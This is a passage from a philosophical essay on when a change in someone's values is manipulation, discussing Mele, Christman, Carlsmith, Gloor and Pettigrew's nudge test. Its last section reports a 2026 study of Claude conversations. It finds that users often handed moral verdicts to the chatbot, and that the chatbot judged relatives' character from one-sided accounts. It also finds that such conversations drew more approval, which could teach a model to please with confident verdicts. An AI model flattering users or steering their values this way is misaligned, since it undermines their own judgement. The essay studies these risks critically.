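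If only their present states of mind mattered, we would have to judge Beth and Chuck the same way. Many philosophers conclude from cases like Beth's that moral responsibility depends partly on a person's history, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) explains. Mele argues that the manipulators bypassed Beth's capacities to control her mental life, such as her ability to assess a value critically before adopting it. Chuck used those capacities for a terrible purpose. So a legitimate route can lead to an atrocious morality, and a veto that ruled out only illegitimate routes would not have stopped him.

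Beth's case also raises a problem about which values get the veto. Suppose doctors offer to restore her old values the next day. Her existing values are now Chuck's, so she resists. If existing values may block any change their holder would resist, the veto will protect the work of any manipulators who finish before anyone notices. To avoid this, we have to deny the veto to values that a person acquired illegitimately. So before Ana can object to her hosts' methods on grounds of mercy, somebody could ask how she came to value mercy.

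Ana learned mercy as a child. Suppose that when her grandmother first sent her up to the attic with soup for the deserters, six-year-old Ana was frightened of them, cried and hid under the table. She attended to what was happening and resisted it, so by Christman's first condition, the mercy that grew out of those visits might not be hers. We could reply that a frightened six-year-old isn't reflecting rationally and ask whether the adult Ana would have resisted. She wouldn't have, but those visits shaped her adult judgment.

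Small children have few capacities for controlling their mental lives, so parents have little to bypass. One of Mele's critics has therefore suggested applying a historical requirement only to developed adults, with a different account for people whose characters are still forming. This seems sensible, but it treats all childhoods alike. Ana's mercy, the elder's honour and the opinions of a boy whose parents taught him to despise foreigners all pass.

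In a 2025 paper, Mele considers whether responsible agents must have a certain kind of history or must only lack a certain kind. The two views differ about imaginary adults who have just come into existence with a full set of values. If such people could be responsible for what they do next, it is enough that nothing has gone wrong in an agent's past. The second view suits Ana better because she doesn't have to prove that she chose mercy, and anyone who wants to dismiss it has to show what was wrong with the way she learned it.

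Resistance can also be misguided. Huckleberry Finn scolds himself for his loyalty to Jim, so if he had noticed it growing, he might well have fought it. Under Christman's conditions, that loyalty, the best thing about him, would then not count as his own. We could avoid this result by saying that his upbringing had inhibited his reflection, but it is hard to say that without relying on our own view of slavery.

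Christman later made alienation central to his account, a change that Quante (2012) examines in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*. On this view, roughly, a value is a person's own unless she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. This gives the right answer about the soup, which Ana remembers with love. It doesn't help Huck, who already sees his sympathy as a kind of weakness. And Elsa might be grateful even after learning exactly what the cult put in her drinks, in which case the view would seem to count her values as her own.

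### A novel without a false sentence

It is easy to object to having your values changed by drugs or midnight surgery. Carlsmith describes a harder case to classify, a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists but contains no falsehoods or obvious logical errors. If you consider yourself an altruist and learn that reading it will make you an egoist too, you might call it brainwashing, even though you will say afterwards that it showed you a more compelling way to live.

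The change looks legitimate by Ammann's criterion, since you can close the book on any page. Christman's first condition gives no clear answer, because it depends on when we look for resistance. You might hide the book today, but by chapter ten you would be paying close attention and wouldn't want to resist. If we count only the resistance of a reader halfway through, any sufficiently gradual persuasion will meet the condition. But people could reject every argument they expected to lose if we count the resistance of someone who hasn't started.

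Carlsmith mentions a possible test, which he credits to Carl Shulman, that treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. The test is appealing because such persuasion is no evidence that a claim is right. Suppose Ana thinks a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and an orator then convinces her of it. If he can convince nine listeners in ten of anything he likes, the chance is still 10 per cent. If he convinces nine in ten when he is right but only one in ten when he is wrong, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

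But the test is too broad. Carlsmith points out that people become attached to their home town and family more or less regardless of what these are like. If Ana's grandmother had taught her to repay every insult, Ana would probably have loved her anyway and learned that lesson instead of mercy. Similarly, her two years of friendship in the valley would have drawn her towards almost anything her friends believed. So the test gives her the same reason to doubt her attachment to mercy as her attraction to honour.

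The test also permits too much. The novel converts readers because of its content, and an author who put a different philosophy into the same plot might convert nobody. The test therefore doesn't rule the novel out.

Realists could look for a different fault by asking whether the novel would have converted its readers even if egoism were false. If the basic truths of morality couldn't have been different, we can't answer this by considering what would happen if they were, but we can look at other novels. If equally gifted novelists turn egoists into altruists just as reliably, a reader's conversion is mostly evidence of the novelist's skill.

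A subjectivist has more trouble saying what would be wrong. The orator seemed suspect because his listeners' opinions didn't track the truth, but subjectivism holds that there is no independent truth about values to track. Carlsmith also imagines bliss-producing machines whose users come to regard time inside them as the highest good. We can call this an addiction, or say that the users have discovered how good the experience is for them. He doubts that the facts about the machine and the brain will settle which description is right.

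### Moralities that spread well

Ana could refuse to read the novel, but a person who refuses every book that might change her mind will also miss the good ones. Writing in 2024 about how a future civilisation should reflect on its values, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center described this as a conflict between two aims, avoiding traps and exploring widely enough to come across a good value system at least once.

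In that essay, a value system is viral for a person if merely considering it makes her more likely than not to adopt it permanently. It is bad for her if it is at most 1 per cent as good as the one she would reach through perfect reflection. A trap is a value system that is both viral and bad for her. Traps could exist because the features that help a morality spread needn't make it good. For instance, most people who adopt a morality that forbids considering any other will stick with it.

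The author expected good moralities to spread somewhat better than bad ones, but this may not protect people much from adopting a bad one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 moralities out of 1,000 are good. If 20 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones are viral, there are 20 good viral moralities and 45 bad ones. A good morality is then four times as likely to be viral as a bad one, but most viral moralities are still bad. Winning over a whole valley or city is some evidence that a morality is good, but perhaps not enough to justify living by it.

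If some moralities are traps, people can't always entertain one first and decide later whether to adopt it, because entertaining it may be enough to convert them. They would have to recognise the trap before entertaining it, which is difficult because the best ideas probably also win over people who entertain them.

One reader proposed that we owe a hearing only to value systems that tell their followers to keep listening to other systems. Ana could apply this rule by checking whether the elders mind her writing to her sister, and whether they would let her children go to school in the city. The rule is fair, since the elders could apply it to her compatriots too. But it would miss subtler traps, such as a morality that praises open-mindedness while teaching its followers to find every rival faintly ridiculous. Another reader thought that checking whether people can be brought out of a value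 system would be more practical than judging whether they entered it for good reasons.

The author's more technical suggestion was a proof that a value system has some desirable property, which someone could check without being exposed to the system. An everyday version would be to study the novel's readers without reading it. A curious altruist could, for example, talk to the children of people who have finished it.

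### Guarding some convictions

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, describes two ways of reflecting at opposite ends of a scale. A person who reflects conservatively has formed some convictions, meaning opinions she protects from change, and thinks about everything else while holding those fixed. A person who reflects with a completely open mind starts with no convictions and puts off forming any while she tries to learn as much as possible.

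Gloor thinks neither approach is better for everyone, and that hardly anyone should take either to the extreme. Open-mindedness is clearly right for someone who doesn't yet understand the options. Decent and intelligent people have often failed to notice the moral catastrophes of their own time, and we have no reason to think we are different. But open-minded reflection has to end at some point. If realism is true, it should end when the person knows enough to see the answer. Gloor doubts that there is a single answer, and so thinks no stopping point is obviously right. Someone who keeps waiting to discover her values may find that no particular set is hers.

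Waiting is also a choice, because a person who leaves everything to reflection has made herself someone who trusts that process more than her own moral intuitions. Some people do trust it more, but Gloor sees no reason why everyone should, or why any one person should on every subject.

Someone can hold convictions of this kind without believing that everyone else is mistaken. Gloor compares them to an athlete's goal. A runner can train towards the ideal body for a marathon while knowing that a weightlifter wants a different one. Similarly, Ana might conclude that honour is a coherent way to live and still be committed to mercy. A realist would find this too relaxed about killing, because athletes with different goals needn't disagree about anything.

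Ana could refuse to reconsider her opposition to killing, leave her other values open to change, and listen to the elders without much fear of becoming a killer by accident. But a slaveholder could protect his belief that he has a right to his slaves in the same way, while staying open-minded about unrelated matters such as poetry.

Guarding a conviction also brings back the kind of veto that the proposal was meant to avoid. Ana was supposed to use her values to judge how they change, but not what they become. If she rejects any process that might end in killing, she is judging the process by its outcome. If she doesn't, a gentle, honest and patient elder may eventually lead her to kill someone without her veto ever applying.

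### When a nudge creates its own approval

Economists and lawyers have faced a similar problem with nudges, which influence a choice by changing how it is presented without removing any options. For example, a library cafeteria might list the healthy dishes first because people tend to pick what they see first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. This means the judgement people would make afterwards if they had all the evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought.

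One test of a nudge is whether the people nudged approve of it afterwards. This works for nudging diners toward a healthy lunch, because they already wanted to be healthy. L. A. Paul and Sunstein noticed that the test fails when the nudge changes what people value, because the nudge then creates the approval that is supposed to justify it. For example, if a government pushed a reluctant man into adopting a child and he came to value being a father, the government would have done nothing wrong by this test.

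An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the change in values, but Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Nudging for changing selves* that this isn't enough. He compares two people who are thinking about adopting a child.

| | Value placed on a child-free life | Value placed on life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
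| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adopting passes the repaired test. But he would go from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. He would do better to stay child-free and keep his present values, even though he would slightly regret not having children.

Pettigrew therefore applies the before-and-after test to the weighted average of a person's selves, as in his theory of choice. Suppose the present self gets three-quarters of the weight. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the happy parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, which is more than 12. He would favour parenthood afterwards too, so the government may nudge him.

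This second result is uncomfortable, because nudging a contented man into parenthood was the example that made the original test look wrong. The new test would forbid the nudge only if he gave his present self more than 29/30 of the weight. Pettigrew can say that the man's own weights decide the matter, not the government's. But, as with the fanatic, a later self who was enthusiastic enough could still justify the nudge.

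People have often never thought about how much weight to give their later selves. Pettigrew asks whether a government may nudge such a man into parenthood if he would have decided against it had he thought about the weights. The nudge seems wrong, but Pettigrew denies that this is because it violates the man's autonomy. Nobody chooses all their ends alone, since everyone starts with ends that came from family, friends and society. Many liberals therefore require only, for autonomy, that people endorse their ends after reflecting on how they got them, and the man does so once he is a father.

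He suggests that this is wrong because a government has too much power over people's lives to be allowed to shape what they want. Putting party propaganda in schools would be wrong for the same reason. This may explain why we worry more about some influences on Ana than others. A friend who lends her a saga has little hold over her, but the elders decide whether she has a house and firewood in January, so even mild pressure from them deserves suspicion.

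### Taking moral judgements from a chatbot

Chatbots now influence many people's moral judgements, and researchers can study people's conversations with them in large numbers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had between 12 and 19 December 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. To protect privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. When they checked the classifier, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

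Among other things, they measured the potential for distorted value judgements, which arises when a user hands moral questions over to the chatbot. At the bottom of the scale, the chatbot helps a user work out what she thinks, or offers several points of view. At the top, the user treats the chatbot's values as more authoritative than her own, for example by telling it that she trusts its judgement over hers and asking it for verdicts on her marriage, her children and her politics.

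Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean at least 10,000 severe cases daily. In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, users typically asked directly whether they or someone else had been wrong, and seldom argued with the answer. The chatbot often judged the character of partners and relatives based only on the user's account.

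These figures measure an opportunity for values to change. To find out whether any had changed illegitimately, Sharma and colleagues had to distinguish adopting foreign values from ordinary thinking. They counted a user only if she took on a value because of the chatbot and later regretted or disowned it for that reason. They excluded users who explored a viewpoint without adopting it, changed their minds after a factual correction, or thought an idea through and felt that the new view was their own.

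They found no such cases in the 1.5 million conversations, but about 0.048 per cent showed signs that a user had come to believe something false, and 0.018 per cent that a user had acted on the chatbot's guidance and regretted it.

The zero is weak evidence that chatbots don't change people's values illegitimately. Each conversation was examined separately, so a user who had second thoughts a month later would be counted only if she returned to that conversation and said so. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that people can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. The results also come from one company's product in one week, and about 60 per cent of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so other or newer models may behave differently.

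A deeper problem with using regret is that Beth doesn't regret her new cruelty any more than Elsa regrets loving jazz. If a chatbot replaced somebody's values so thoroughly that she was pleased with the result, this measure wouldn't detect the problem and might even count the change as learning. A test based on regret fails when the influence itself removes the regret, much as Thaler and Sunstein's test fails when the influence creates the approval.

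Approval at the time is no safer a guide. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. People may have good reasons to like a clear verdict, but someone who only wanted to please them would also learn to give one.

A better study would also record what people thought beforehand, including which kinds of influence they were willing to accept, and would ask them again long after the conversation ended. Ana could have done something similar by writing to her sister, before her first winter in the valley, that she was willing to be changed by arguments, stories and what she saw, but not by hunger, drink or fear of being sent away. If she later wrote home that she had taken the oath, her sister could ask which of these had led her to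 take it. Ana might still be mistaken about the cause, and her sister might not want to believe her even if she were right.
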